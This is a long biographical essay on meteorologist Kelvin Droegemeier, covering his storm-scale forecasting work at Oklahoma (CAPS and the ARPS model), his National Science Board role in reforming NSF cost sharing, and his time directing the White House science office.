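# Kelvin Droegemeier: from Oklahoma storm science to White House science adviser

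## Training and storm-scale forecasting at the University of Oklahoma

Kelvin Droegemeier (born 1958) is an American meteorologist who helped make it possible to forecast individual thunderstorms by computer. He spent most of his career at the University of Oklahoma, where he moved from research into research administration, and then directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Several of his posts involve the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research across most sciences.

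- 1985: joins the Oklahoma faculty
- 1989: co-founds the Center for Analysis and Prediction of Storms (CAPS), which he directs from 1994 to 2006
- 2003: co-founds a radar research centre, CASA, and becomes its deputy director
- 2004–2016: sits on the National Science Board, which oversees NSF
- By 2008: associate vice president for research at Oklahoma; later heads the university's research and joins the state's cabinet
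- January 2019–January 2021: directs OSTP, and for part of that time is also acting director of NSF
- By 2024: at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign

### Storm chasing and simulated outflows

Droegemeier comes from Ellsworth, a farming town in Kansas. He earned his bachelor's degree at Oklahoma in 1980, according to his official biography of August 2008, *Dr. Kelvin K. Droegemeier*. As an undergraduate he chased storms with a team testing Doppler radar, then still a research instrument. The team aimed to show that the new tool could improve storm surveillance, according to Gibson's profile for NSF, *From chasing storms to shaping science policy*. Conventional radar shows where the rain and hail are and how intense the storm is. Doppler radar also detects whether rain is moving toward or away from the antenna, because that motion shifts the frequency of the returning signal.

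Droegemeier earned a master's degree in 1982 and a doctorate in 1985 at the University of Illinois under Robert Wilhelmson. Wilhelmson and Joseph Klemp had published one of the early three-dimensional computer models of a thunderstorm in 1978.

Droegemeier's doctoral research was on thunderstorm outflow. Evaporating rain chills the air, which sinks and spreads sideways when it reaches the ground. The leading edge of this outflow is the gust front. The most concentrated downdrafts, called microbursts, can bring down an aircraft near a runway. In *The Numerical Simulation of Thunderstorm Outflow Dynamics*, Droegemeier (1985) built two models of a vertical slice through an outflow, one with the full equations for a compressible fluid and one with simplified equations that needed less computation. Neither included rain or cloud. He introduced the cold air from the side, from above, or by cooling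 a patch of air, and checked how much the choice mattered. The models reproduced Kelvin–Helmholtz billows, the rolling waves that form where one layer of fluid slides over another. These had been seen in laboratory tanks for years, but no earlier outflow model had produced them. Wind and stability in the surrounding air and friction at the ground all changed the outflow's behaviour a good deal.

Droegemeier and Wilhelmson (1987) then simplified the problem further in the first of two papers. They let cold air into a calm, dry atmosphere and varied, one at a time, its depth, how much colder it was than its surroundings (the temperature deficit), and how that deficit changed with height. In simple theory, the front's speed should grow roughly as the square root of *g* × depth × (temperature deficit ÷ air temperature). For a pool 1 km deep and 5 degrees colder than air at 300 kelvin, that gives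 about 13 metres per second, times a factor near one. In the simulations, air circulated inside the raised "head" at the front of the outflow. This circulation depended mainly on how the temperature varied with height, and it helped set both the front's speed and the head's depth. Pressure at the ground jumped before the cold air arrived because the two air masses were colliding. The billows matched laboratory eddies in size and behaviour, but they also changed with the grid spacing and the smoothing that the program applied, so some of their detail came from the numerical method.

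### From invented storms to real ones

All of this work was simulation, like nearly all thunderstorm modelling at the time. *The Advanced Regional Prediction System (ARPS)* (Xue, Droegemeier and Wong, 2000) describes how modellers usually started with a horizontally uniform atmosphere and added an artificial disturbance, often a bubble of warm air, to set off a storm. The experiment worked if the simulated storm rotated and rained like a real one, even if it didn't match a particular storm in a particular place.

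Numerical weather prediction starts from observations and solves the equations of atmospheric motion, heat and moisture on a grid. A storm-scale forecast, which represents single thunderstorms and their updrafts and downdrafts, needs a grid spacing of a few kilometres or less, with starting values for wind, temperature, pressure and moisture at every point. Weather balloons are launched hundreds of kilometres apart, too far apart to supply these values. Radar observes in enough detail, but it doesn't measure temperature or pressure, and it measures only the part of the wind's motion that is along its beam. A 30 m/s wind registers as 30 m/s if it blows straight at the antenna, 15 m/s if it blows at 60 degrees to the beam, and zero if it blows directly across it.

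Meteorologists therefore have to infer the rest. The drift of echoes between scans gives some information about the crosswind, and conservation of mass links horizontal motion to vertical motion. They can then use the winds at successive times and the equations of motion to calculate the differences in pressure and temperature that must have accelerated the air. In the mid-1980s Douglas Lilly, a senior Oklahoma meteorologist, began working with a graduate student, Dawn Wolfsberg, on retrieving these quantities from a single radar's data. Droegemeier's conference abstract for the fifteenth anniversary of CAPS, *The Numerical Prediction of Storm-Scale Weather*, traces the proposal for the centre to that work.

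Many meteorologists doubted that single storms could be predicted, even with a perfect method for filling the gaps. Their doubts came from Edward Lorenz's work in the 1960s, which showed that small errors in the starting state grow until they ruin a forecast, and do so soonest at the smallest scales. Gao, Heinselman and colleagues (2024) recall in *The Numerical Prediction of Severe Convective Storms*, a review that Droegemeier co-wrote, that this theory made explicit storm prediction look highly improbable. The counter-argument was that fronts, hills and pools of moist air help determine where storms form, and that these features are larger and last longer than the storms.

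In 1989 NSF made CAPS one of its first 11 Science and Technology Centers, chosen from 330 proposals. A university column of the time, *You Don't Like Oklahoma Weather?*, put the award at $4.9 million and gave some credit to $22,000 in private donations, which had helped prepare the bid from 1986 on. The timing was also good because the government was about to install some 160 Doppler radars across the country and parallel supercomputers were becoming available to university scientists.

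### How ARPS makes a forecast

CAPS wrote its own forecasting model, the Advanced Regional Prediction System (ARPS), and released the first version in 1992. Xue, Wang and colleagues explain in *The Advanced Regional Prediction System (ARPS)* (2003) why the centre did not adapt an existing model. Individual researchers had written most of the older models for their own problems, often with little documentation and for computers that were going out of use, so adding radar data to them would have been slow.

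A forecast starts with collecting and checking observations from ground stations, balloons, upward-pointing wind profilers, satellites and radars. Data assimilation then combines these observations with a model's estimate, called the background, to produce the starting state of the forecast. The background usually comes from an earlier or coarser forecast. ARPS originally corrected the background toward the observations in repeated passes. A separate cloud analysis used radar echoes to place rain, snow and hail inside the storms and to warm the air there, since condensing water releases heat.

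By 2001 CAPS was also building a variational scheme, which looks for the atmospheric state *x* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

J(x) = ½ (x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + ½ [H(x) − y]ᵀ R⁻¹ [H(x) − y] + J_c

Here x_b is the background and y the observations. H converts a model state into what the instruments would have measured, so radar measurements of speed along the beam can be used directly. B and R describe the expected errors of the background and the observations, and J_c penalises states that break physical rules such as conservation of mass. For a single temperature, if the background is 20 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees and a thermometer reads 23 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, the minimum is at 22.4 °C, closer to the thermometer reading because its typical error is smaller.

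From the starting state, ARPS steps forward in time using equations for momentum, heat, mass, water in its various forms, and small-scale turbulence. The equations are compressible, which means they allow sound waves. These waves do not matter for the weather, but they add a lot of computation. In the simplest schemes, the calculation becomes unstable if anything crosses more than one grid cell in a single time step. On a 2 km grid, sound at 340 m/s crosses a cell in about 6 seconds, while a 50 m/s wind takes 40. Recomputing everything in steps short enough for sound would take roughly 610 full steps for each hour of forecast, compared with 90 for the wind.

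ARPS avoids this problem with a technique from Klemp and Wilhelmson's 1978 model. It calculates the slow, computationally demanding processes once per large step and advances only the terms that carry sound in small steps in between, about seven in this example. Real runs use shorter steps than these limits, for accuracy. In the vertical, where grid levels are often much closer together, ARPS solves for sound implicitly, so the thin layers do not require even smaller steps. Each calculation needs values only from neighbouring grid points, so a parallel computer can divide the map into patches and give one to each processor.

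ARPS produces maps of predicted wind, temperature and rain. It also calculates the radar echo that its predicted rain, snow and hail would produce, so forecasters can compare the prediction with radar observations. A grid with 2 or 3 km spacing is far too coarse to represent a tornado, so ARPS could at most predict a storm rotating in a way that makes tornadoes likely.

### Arkansas and Fort Worth

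On 21 January 1999, 56 tornadoes struck Arkansas, which averaged 21 a year, and killed eight people. CAPS was running ARPS in real time that week on a 3 km grid, but the published forecast is a later rerun with larger areas and a finer grid. Xue and colleagues nested a 2 km grid inside a 6 km grid, which was itself inside a 32 km grid, and started all three at 6 a.m. local time. No storms had formed yet, so there were no radar echoes of them to put in, and ARPS had to generate the storms from the larger weather pattern.

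It did so more than 8 hours into the run. By 5 p.m. both radar and the model showed about a dozen storm cells over the region. Many of the simulated cells were rotating, and through the evening they merged into a line much as the real ones did. The errors were small enough for a forecaster to tolerate. The model's first storms in the south-west came about two hours late, and positions were off by up to a couple of counties, each some 20 km across. ARPS also exaggerated the storms near the northern border and missed two groups outside the main line. The results depended on grid spacing, as the 6 km run was up to four hours late and the 32 km run never produced separate cells.

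The 32 km grid kept taking in new observations every hour through the first 24 hours, so some information from after 6 a.m. could have leaked into the finer grids through their edges, as the paper acknowledges. The leak was probably small, given the size of the area the 6 km grid covered, but the run was not quite the forecast that someone could have made that morning.

The team used the Fort Worth test to find out whether radar data could improve a forecast once storms had formed. A tornado hit the city's downtown at about 6:15 p.m. on 28 March 2000, and a second touched down in nearby Arlington half an hour later. The team ran the forecast three ways on a 3 km grid. One run started at 4 p.m. from a single analysis that included data from four radars, and it missed the cluster of storms that produced the tornadoes. Another started the same way at 5 p.m. and had the storms in roughly the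 right places, but never developed the strengthening rotation. For the main run, the team added radar and surface data every 15 minutes from 4 to 5 p.m., then let the model run without new data. At 6 p.m. in the simulation, a storm with strong converging winds at its base was directly over downtown Fort Worth.

After that the forecast became less accurate. One simulated storm split in two, although the real one did not, and two simulated gust fronts collided and set off a storm that never appeared on radar. By 8 p.m. the main storm was about 25 km out of place. The likely cause was the storm outflow, the subject of Droegemeier's thesis, which was too strong in the simulation, perhaps because the cloud analysis had put in too much rain.

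These two cases are enough to refute the claim that such forecasts are impossible in principle, at least when the surrounding weather strongly favours storms. The Fort Worth runs also make a fair comparison, since they used the same storm and model and changed only the starting data. But the paper calls these "two rather successful cases", and both were days on which disaster struck, so they can't show the success rate or how often ARPS would have forecast violent storms over a city that had a quiet evening. That requires forecasts made every day, before anyone knows the outcome. CAPS had run seasonal trials since the mid-1990s and began a more systematic series in 2008. Gao and colleagues summarise rainfall forecast scores from the 2008 season, which showed that radar data improved forecasts for up to 9 hours.

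### Dividing the credit

Short accounts of Droegemeier's career tend to compress this history. Gibson says he co-founded and directed CAPS in 1989, which leaves out Lilly's five years as its first director. Droegemeier directed the center from 1994 to 2006, so he was in charge for most of the real-time trials and for both published tests. The 2008 series took place under his successors.

Ming Xue is first author of the main ARPS papers; Droegemeier is second in the 2000 paper and last of five in the 2003 one. The 2008 biography credits Droegemeier with "leading the early development" of the system, which fits the author lists if "early" is read literally. Droegemeier seems to have set the project's direction, found the money and partners, and contributed to the science, with Xue leading work on the model as published. Other colleagues built whole components, including Keith Brewster, who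 worked on the data analysis, and Jidong Gao, who worked on the variational scheme. According to CAPS, Xue was director of the centre by 2022.

Droegemeier's role is clearer in the projects that took the work outside the university. He led Project Hub-CAPS, a partnership with American Airlines that tailored forecasts to airport operations. In 1998 the project ran ARPS four times a day at 27 km spacing and at least once a day at 9 km, which is still too coarse for single storms. The partnership led him to start a private company in 2000. When the research project ended, the airline bought the service under contract from Weather Decision Technologies, according to the project's entry in a federal listing, *Project Hub-CAPS*.

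He also started and led the Collaborative Radar Acquisition Field Test (CRAFT), which began in late 1999 with government, university and private partners. The national radars produced far more data than most users could get in real time. The Fort Worth runs used a reduced product, with only the four lowest scans and wind speeds rounded to steps of about 5 m/s, because that was what most of the country could get. CRAFT sent the full data over the internet at low cost as the radars collected it, and the permanent archive later received its data the same way. This may be his most widely used contribution, since it serves forecasters who issue warnings even if they never look at a storm-scale model.

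CASA, the centre for Collaborative Adaptive Sensing of the Atmosphere, tried to fill a gap in radar coverage that CRAFT could not. The Earth curves away beneath a radar beam, so 200 km from a national radar, its lowest scan passes roughly 4 km above the ground and misses the layer where tornadoes touch down. CASA planned to put small, inexpensive Doppler radars on mobile-phone towers. The University of Massachusetts Amherst led the centre, with CAPS among its partners.

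### Storm-scale forecasting in 2025 and 2026

ARPS never became the national forecasting model, but CAPS joined federal laboratories in developing the Weather Research and Forecasting model (WRF), which had much the same goals. Two US storm-scale systems run on WRF: the hourly High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR) and the experimental Warn-on-Forecast System. The latter takes in radar and satellite data every 15 minutes over a 900 km square that moves to wherever storms threaten, an approach Droegemeier had suggested in 1997. In November 2026 the National Weather Service introduced the Rapid Refresh Forecast System, also on a 3 km grid. *Incredible rainfall causes flash flooding that leaves 2 dead in Florida* (Gerard, 2026) lists four older systems that the service retired on 3 November. HRRR is still running, according to slides by Turner, a NOAA scientist, and the National Weather Service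 reports that its new system did about as well as HRRR in three windstorms in June 2026. Machine learning is now used in two ways. *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance from the Warn-on-Forecast System* (2026) keeps the physical model and trains on its output. StormScope, the model in *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026), uses no physical equations and learns from radar, lightning and satellite records. Its developers argue for it partly on speed, because storms in physical models typically need tens of minutes to take shape and Warn-on-Forecast needs more than 15 minutes to absorb new data and produce a forecast.

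## Research administration, the National Science Board and the Oklahoma cabinet

In 1987 NSF gave Droegemeier a five-year Presidential Young Investigator Award, which required him to find matching money from industry and other sources. In *Trump Picks Meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier to Lead White House Science Office*, Thomas and Ambrose (2018) trace his start in science policy to that search. Twenty years later he was leading a rewrite of NSF's rules on matching money.

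### The National Science Board's two jobs

The National Science Board oversees NSF and advises the president and Congress. The president appoints all 25 members, including the NSF director. George W. Bush chose Droegemeier in 2004, and Barack Obama extended his term in 2011. Droegemeier was vice chairman from 2012 to 2016.

The National Science Board oversees NSF by setting its policies and approving its new programmes, its largest awards and its budget request before the White House budget office sees it. In *Kelvin Droegemeier Articulates a Vision for American Science*, a podcast interview from Issues in Science and Technology, Droegemeier describes how the board approves telescopes, ships and other projects costing $100 million or more. Members evaluate the proposal, hear from NSF staff and then authorise the director to make the award. The board also hires and can fire NSF's inspector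 general, an arrangement he thinks no other agency has.

In its advisory role, the board can study any subject without being asked. Every two years it publishes *Science and Engineering Indicators*, which contains statistics on subjects such as degrees and patents but no recommendations. The board can change NSF's own rules, but its advice does not bind other agencies.

Droegemeier had one of 25 votes on the National Science Board, but he had more influence in the groups he led. By 2008 he chaired the Committee on Programs and Plans. He also chaired or co-chaired task forces on hurricane research, mid-sized research facilities, the scientific workforce and the troubled National Ecological Observatory Network. The task force on cost sharing had the clearest result.

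### How cost sharing favoured rich universities

Cost sharing is the part of a funded project's cost that the university itself pays. There are several kinds, and NSF now treats them very differently.

| Kind | How it arises | Can NSF audit it? | NSF's rule since January 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | NSF requires it in the call for proposals | Yes | Rare, and needs the director's approval |
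| Voluntary committed | The university pledges it in the proposal | Yes | Banned unless the call provides for it |
| Voluntary uncommitted | The university adds it after winning the grant | No | Allowed |

Voluntary pledges caused most of the trouble. Suppose two universities each propose $1 million of equally good work. The first pledges $300,000 of its own money, so NSF would pay $700,000. The second has nothing to spare and asks for the full $1 million. An NSF programme officer with $7 million could support ten projects like the first or seven like the second. NSF told its officers and reviewers to ignore such pledges, which would leave the two proposals tied, but anyone tempted to use the pledge to break the tie would favour the first university. The National Science Board's *Report to Congress on Cost Sharing Policies at the National Science Foundation* (2008) repeated an old worry that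 wealthy institutions could "buy their way" into programmes.

Universities had a reason to make pledges even if NSF's staff did what they were supposed to. Researchers widely believed that pledges helped, and an applicant who believed that would not want to be the only one without a pledge.

Once NSF made the award, the pledge became binding, and the university had to track and report it. Pledges also reduced what the university recovered for indirect costs, which are research expenses such as buildings, power and administration that it cannot easily charge to one project. Roughly, the government pays these at a rate equal to the university's indirect costs divided by its spending on research projects, and that spending includes pledged money. A university with $50 million in indirect costs and $100 million in federally paid projects has a rate of 50%. If it pledges another $5 million, its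 project spending rises to $105 million and its rate falls to 47.6%. It then recovers about $2.4 million less on the same $100 million of federal work, in addition to spending the $5 million it pledged.

### The 2009 reform

The board had already tried a simpler remedy in 2004, when it dropped every cost-sharing requirement that individual NSF programmes had set. The only requirement left was a 1% contribution that Congress demanded on unsolicited proposals until 2007. The change removed a barrier for poorer universities, but it weakened programmes that depended on outside partners, because a university recruiting companies for a joint research centre could no longer cite an NSF requirement when asking them for money. Voluntary pledges were still legal.

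Some board members raised these problems in February 2007, and that August Congress ordered a review. The board set up its task force in October with Droegemeier as chairman. He had direct experience of one of the affected programmes, because CASA, the radar centre where he was deputy director, was an NSF Engineering Research Center.

The task force's first report, in February 2008, called for mandatory cost sharing to return in three programmes: Engineering Research Centers, Industry/University Cooperative Research Centers, and EPSCoR, which builds up research in states and territories. After more round tables and two periods of public comment, the National Science Board published *Investing in the Future* (2009). The main two of its eight recommendations were to keep mandatory cost sharing for a few programmes that could not work without it, and to ban voluntary cost-sharing pledges from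 all proposals.

Restoring mandatory cost sharing is consistent with banning voluntary cost sharing because the two affect competition differently. NSF announces a mandatory contribution in advance, and paying it only makes a university eligible. Paying more earns no extra credit. With a voluntary pledge, a university can try to outbid its competitors. Mandatory contributions can still shut out a university that can't afford them, which is one reason the board wanted them to be rare and let programmes set different amounts for different types of institution.

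The board also told NSF to stop underfunding its programmes. Some programmes offered about half the money their stated goals required, so applicants felt they had to make up the rest. The board wanted better training for programme officers, who might hint during budget talks that a university should contribute.

NSF put the changes into its rules for proposals due on or after 18 January 2011. Applicants now describe their laboratories, equipment and staff in a separate section, without financial figures. NSF (2010) warned universities that it may decline a proposal that still pledges to share costs, or return it unreviewed. Under NSF's *Implementation of the 2nd NSB Cost Sharing Report*, five programmes required cost sharing: the three that the board had named and two that Congress had chosen. If NSF cuts a proposed budget by 10% or more, it must also reduce the work it expects, so that the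 university doesn't have to cover the gap. The ban still generally applies, although NSF has since added cost-sharing requirements for a few other programmes, including one for cloud computing.

Droegemeier can fairly claim to have led this reform, though Congress had ordered the review and the full board had to approve the result. Jennifer Richards, a member of the board's staff, did a significant part of the drafting.

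It is harder to say how much fairer the competition became. The National Science Board acknowledged that it had little robust quantitative evidence. NSF kept no separate record of voluntary pledges. Its budget form combined them with mandatory contributions and did not capture promises that applicants made elsewhere in a proposal. The task force had planned a national web survey in 2008, but the final report relies on round tables, written comments and existing literature. Without a baseline, nobody can check how often applicants won grants because of pledges before the ban, or whether poorer universities did better afterwards.

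The new rules also preserve part of rich universities' advantage. Reviewers still assess the resources section, where a university may list equipment that it will provide only if it wins funding, as long as it doesn't state the cost.

### Hurricanes, risky research and paperwork

Other board studies in these years covered hurricane science and "potentially transformative" research, meaning work that might change a field but could easily fail. Droegemeier tells Issues in Science and Technology that the country has lost the habit of taking such risks and too often funds "safe science", where preliminary results already suggest that a project will succeed. He cites CAPS as an example of a risky project that succeeded.

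He also served on the task force on administrative burdens, which the physicist Arthur Bienenstock chaired. The National Science Board's *Reducing Investigators' Administrative Workload for Federally Funded Research* (2014) proposed that agencies ask for less paperwork at the start and collect the rest only from applicants they are likely to fund. Progress reports would cover research results and little else, and auditors would ask for receipts only for larger purchases. Most of these changes were up to other agencies and the White House budget office, so the board also recommended a permanent committee of agencies and outside groups to work through the rules. Droegemeier later took up the same problem at the White House with a committee of his own.

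The figure he and others cite most often in this debate is that researchers spend 42 to 44% of their time on administration. It comes from three surveys by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and research institutions that works to reduce paperwork. The 2005 survey invited 23,325 researchers and drew 6,081 responses, according to Rockwell (2009), in *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey*. The 2012 survey invited 53,428 leaders of federally funded projects, and 13,453 responses were analysed in *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014). The average was 42% in both surveys. The 2018 survey had 11,167 participants out of 56,869 invited, according to a meeting summary from the University of Miami (2018). IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Reducing Administrative Burden in Federal Research Grants to Universities* gives its result as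 44%.

These are percentages of the time people spend on federally funded research, not of their whole working week. In 2012 respondents spent about half their working time on research, and federal sources paid for about 73% of that research. Multiplying the averages (0.50 × 0.73 × 0.42) gives about 15% of all working time, or nearly a full day (between seven and eight hours) in a 50-hour week. The board didn't mention that the figure covered only federally funded research when it wrote in 2014 that researchers spend 42% "of their time" on administrative tasks.

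The "administration" total also includes writing proposals, which took 15.4% of federal research time in 2012, more than any other category apart from research itself. Managing a project after the award, including hiring, buying supplies and following regulations, took 13.6%. Progress reports and advance approvals made up the remaining 13%. Schneider and colleagues accept that some work on proposals and reports may contribute to the research. Without proposals and reports, the total falls to about a fifth of research time. Droegemeier goes too far when he describes the whole 42 to 44% as "unrelated to the research".

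All the percentages are also uncertain because they are people's own estimates, not records from time sheets. About a quarter of those invited in 2012 gave usable answers. People fed up with paperwork may have been more likely to respond, although the most overloaded may have been too busy. Most respondents in 2012 said that their workload had grown over the previous five or six years, yet the average percentage was the same as in 2005. Both could be true if total hours had risen, but the percentages don't measure total hours.

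The surveys are good evidence that researchers find the burden heavy, and they help identify its worst parts. Among people who worked with animals, almost 80% said complying with animal-care rules took substantial time away from research. The surveys are weaker evidence of how much time reform could save. Respondents thought better administrative help would reduce the 42% to about 31%, so they did not expect most of the burden to disappear. A 2025 National Academies report on research regulation repeats the finding as "more than 40 percent", but Licitra, in *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research*, traces that number to the same series of surveys.

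### Vice president for research at Oklahoma

Droegemeier was the University of Oklahoma's vice president for research from 2009, the year of the cost-sharing report, until 2018. A university research office has more influence over the university's own spending on things like shared equipment, laboratories and start-up packages for new professors than over NSF funding, because NSF decides which projects to fund.

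The ban on pledges gave research administrators more freedom. Professors had often promised university resources in proposals without asking anyone in authority, and a few told the National Science Board that the pledges gave them leverage to build up their laboratories. The board found in 2008 that professors overwhelmingly favoured such cost sharing, while university presidents and research vice presidents generally opposed it because it tied up money they wanted to invest as they chose. Droegemeier, then associate vice president for research, led a reform that suited the administrators. There was a good case that the reform was fair, but it also shifted some control over university money away from individual professors.

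Thomas and Ambrose credit him with building up the university's support for research and overseeing a long-term research strategy, but they give no figures for the results. Total research spending would be a weak test of his work, since it also depends on federal budgets and the grants individual professors win. Before the vice presidency, he had helped set up two supercomputing centres at Oklahoma and founded the Sasaki Institute, a non-profit at the university that tries to put research to use in government and business.

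In 2013 Droegemeier testified to Congress that weather and climate research should support each other, and he worked with Jim Bridenstine, then an Oklahoma congressman, on provisions that became part of a 2017 law on weather research. In 2016 he defended NSF's way of choosing grants against changes that some House Republicans wanted, and urged Congress to reduce paperwork instead.

### Oklahoma's science secretary

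Droegemeier had advised the state government for years before he joined it. Under Governor Brad Henry he chaired a weather and climate team that helped draw up an economic development strategy, according to *Dr. Kelvin K. Droegemeier*. Governor Mary Fallin put him on her new Science and Technology Council in 2011 and made him Secretary of Science and Technology in March 2017. He held the post until January 2019, at first while keeping his university job.

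The secretary advises the governor on how science and technology affect the state's economy and oversees the Oklahoma Center for the Advancement of Science and Technology, a state agency. The portfolio was small, with 26 full-time employees and a budget of $38 million in fiscal year 2011. The job also included coordinating university research with the needs of local business, so for a time Droegemeier had this duty towards all the state's universities while running research at one of them.

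There is little record of what he achieved. He was in office for less than two years, and Thomas and Ambrose mention only that he was responsible for the state's science and technology strategy. In his interview with Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls working with the officials in charge of transport, tourism and agriculture, and discussing new industries in aerospace, natural resources and health. He doesn't name any law, budget or programme that resulted.

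Droegemeier remembers most clearly that his colleagues understood him better when he talked about technology and jobs than about science. They agreed that Oklahoma needed strong research and trusted him to look after it, but they found it hard to see what research did. He thinks this was also somewhat true at the White House, where many people "don't know what to do with the Science Person".

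## Nomination, confirmation and two years at the White House science office

OSTP had no director for almost the first two years of Donald Trump's presidency, the longest gap since Congress created the post in 1976. Its most senior political appointee in that time was Michael Kratsios, who was 31 and had worked for the investor Peter Thiel. News of Droegemeier's nomination broke on 31 July 2018, and Trump announced it the next day. Senators questioned him on 23 August, when the job had been empty for 19 months.

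### The appointment

Some of the praise for Droegemeier reflected relief that someone had been nominated. Kei Koizumi, who had worked at OSTP under Barack Obama, reacted with "wow, they found someone", according to Scientific American's *Trump Taps Meteorologist as White House Science Advisor*. But scientists who had advised Democratic presidents thought he was well qualified. John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, called him a very solid choice. Neal Lane, who had advised Bill Clinton, and Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, supported him in a joint letter, according to Ambrose's (2018) *OSTP Director Nominee Kelvin Droegemeier Receives Bipartisan Backing at Senate Hearing*.

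Droegemeier was a respected researcher who knew how Congress and NSF worked, and presidents of both parties had appointed him to the National Science Board. In 2017 he published a newspaper article urging the White House and Congress to shore up research funding. Howard Bluestein, who taught him in the 1970s, expected him to be polite, listen to all sides and look for middle ground, according to *Policy-fluent meteorologist is Trump's nominee to lead OSTP* (Ambrose, Thomas and Wolfe, 2018).

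Two earlier science advisers, George Kistiakowsky under Dwight Eisenhower and Donald Hornig under Lyndon Johnson, were chemists, although Droegemeier is often called the first who was not a physicist. Scientific American limits the claim to the years since 1976, but even then it depends on a broad definition of physics. Frank Press, Jimmy Carter's adviser, was a geophysicist, and William Graham, who served under Ronald Reagan, had a doctorate in electrical engineering.

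The main doubt was whether Trump would listen to him. Koizumi pointed out that a science adviser's success depends largely on the president. Several earlier directors had also held the rank of assistant to the president, which signals closeness to the president and his senior staff. A spokesman told Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, that Droegemeier would be known as the president's science adviser, but his official White House biography doesn't list the higher rank. Kratsios, who now runs OSTP, signed Kratsios and Vought (2026), *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, as both assistant to the president and director. In April 2019 an interviewer asked Droegemeier whether he had briefed Trump directly on science. According to AIP's *Transcript of FYI phone interview with Kelvin Droegemeier on 4/19/2019* (2019), he replied that he had spoken with the president and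 that Trump took advice from many quarters, but he didn't mention a briefing.

Senators also asked Droegemeier about his views on climate change. He promised to protect federal climate scientists from political punishment and said he was "very excited" to work on the subject, as Marshall (2018) reported in *Science nominee 'very excited' to work on climate*. But when Ted Cruz cited satellite data that he said showed no significant warming for 18 years, Droegemeier said he knew some of the studies and did not study climate himself. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, was disappointed but not surprised, according to The Scientist's *Trump's pick for science advisor dodges climate change question* (2018).

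That answer was evasive for someone who had spent his career on atmospheric models. Eight months later he told AIP that, as a modeller, he knew the limits of climate models "pretty well". He was plainer about the science once in office. At a February 2020 hearing, published as the House Science Committee's *A Review of the Administration's Federal Research and Development Budget Proposal* (2021), he said that greenhouse gases were increasing, that this was related to rising surface temperatures, and that even simple models showed it. He thought the open questions were how fast the climate would warm and what the local effects would be.

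At the confirmation hearing, Droegemeier agreed with Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, that the administration had shown a "lack of appreciation" for keeping science independent of politics, according to ABC News' *Trump's nominee for science advisor pledges to protect scientists from political meddling* (2018). Blumenthal still told Eos that Droegemeier had not been forceful enough.

None of this threatened the nomination. The committee approved him on 5 September without opposition, according to *Droegemeier Officially Sworn In As OSTP Director* (2019). The full Senate confirmed him by voice vote on 2 January 2019, the last full day of that Congress, during a 35-day government shutdown. He took office on 11 January, and Vice President Mike Pence held a ceremonial swearing-in on 11 February.

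### What OSTP can do

OSTP advises the president and helps the White House budget office review research spending each year, as AERA's *Senate Confirms OSTP and Census Bureau Directors* (2019) explains. It also brings agencies together through the National Science and Technology Council, which Droegemeier chaired on Trump's behalf. It does not control the agencies' budgets. The budget office gives each agency a target, the agency drafts a request, the president sends a combined request to Congress, and Congress decides. Each year OSTP and the budget office send agencies a memorandum on which research to favour, but it provides no funding.

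The office was also small. Its staff had fallen from about 130 under Obama to about 50 when Trump nominated Droegemeier. In April 2019 he put the number at 65 to 70, and guessed that OSTP's own budget paid for only about a tenth of them. The rest were on loan, many from the agencies that OSTP was supposed to coordinate. The loans gave him experts he couldn't otherwise afford, but they depended on the agencies' goodwill. When he prepared for his confirmation hearing, the office already had 80 or more projects, on subjects from opioids to space weather.

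His answers to the House Science Committee show that major decisions about science could bypass him. Droegemeier said nobody had consulted him about a proposed Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule that critics said would limit the studies the agency could use in setting regulations. Jennifer Wexton, a Virginia Democrat, asked about two Agriculture Department research agencies that had lost at least 75% of their staff after the department moved them to Kansas City. He said he didn't know enough to judge the effect, that OSTP was not helping them rebuild as far as he knew, and that cabinet departments were free to manage themselves. OSTP couldn't have overruled either decision, but a science adviser could at least have asked how the move was affecting research.

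### The Joint Committee on the Research Environment

Droegemeier's main project used the power OSTP did have, which was to get agencies into the same room. In May 2019 the National Science and Technology Council set up the Joint Committee on the Research Environment, with four subcommittees:

- reducing administrative work for researchers
- improving rigour and integrity in research
- making workplaces safe and inclusive, including by preventing sexual harassment
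- strengthening research security, meaning protection against theft of research and undisclosed foreign influence on it

A 2017 law already required the OSTP director to create a group on administrative work, and Droegemeier added the other subjects, according to IEEE-USA, an engineers' organisation. Combining them made sense because new security forms add paperwork. He warned the House that badly designed security rules could raise researchers' administrative time from the 44% found in the surveys to 60 or 70%, but he gave no calculation for the higher figures.

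The security group, which included the FBI, the State Department and the National Security Agency, had the clearest result. Droegemeier said it met twice a week for ten months, and OSTP held about a dozen regional meetings with researchers. He later told Issues in Science and Technology that his team had made some progress on administrative work, "but not nearly enough". He wanted OSTP to produce common principles on harassment and encourage a change of culture, with training and fair procedures for complaints.

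### Memorandum 33

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 on 14 January 2021, six days before he left office. It required agencies to write new rules, most of them within a year, so the next administration had to do most of the work.

The memorandum centres on disclosure. Project leaders, other key researchers, agency programme officers and scientists at federal laboratories must report their jobs and affiliations, their other research support, any part in a foreign government's talent recruitment programme, and all their academic or professional positions. People who review proposals or sit on advisory panels must report the same things, except for other research support. The requirements cover both foreign and domestic ties, paid or unpaid. For example, a chemist with an NSF grant would have to report an unpaid visiting title at a university in Beijing, as well as two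 students in her laboratory whose salaries that university paid.

Agencies use this information to look for conflicts of interest, where a financial interest could affect the research. They also look for conflicts of commitment, where someone owes incompatible duties to different organisations, for example by promising most of her working time to each of two employers.

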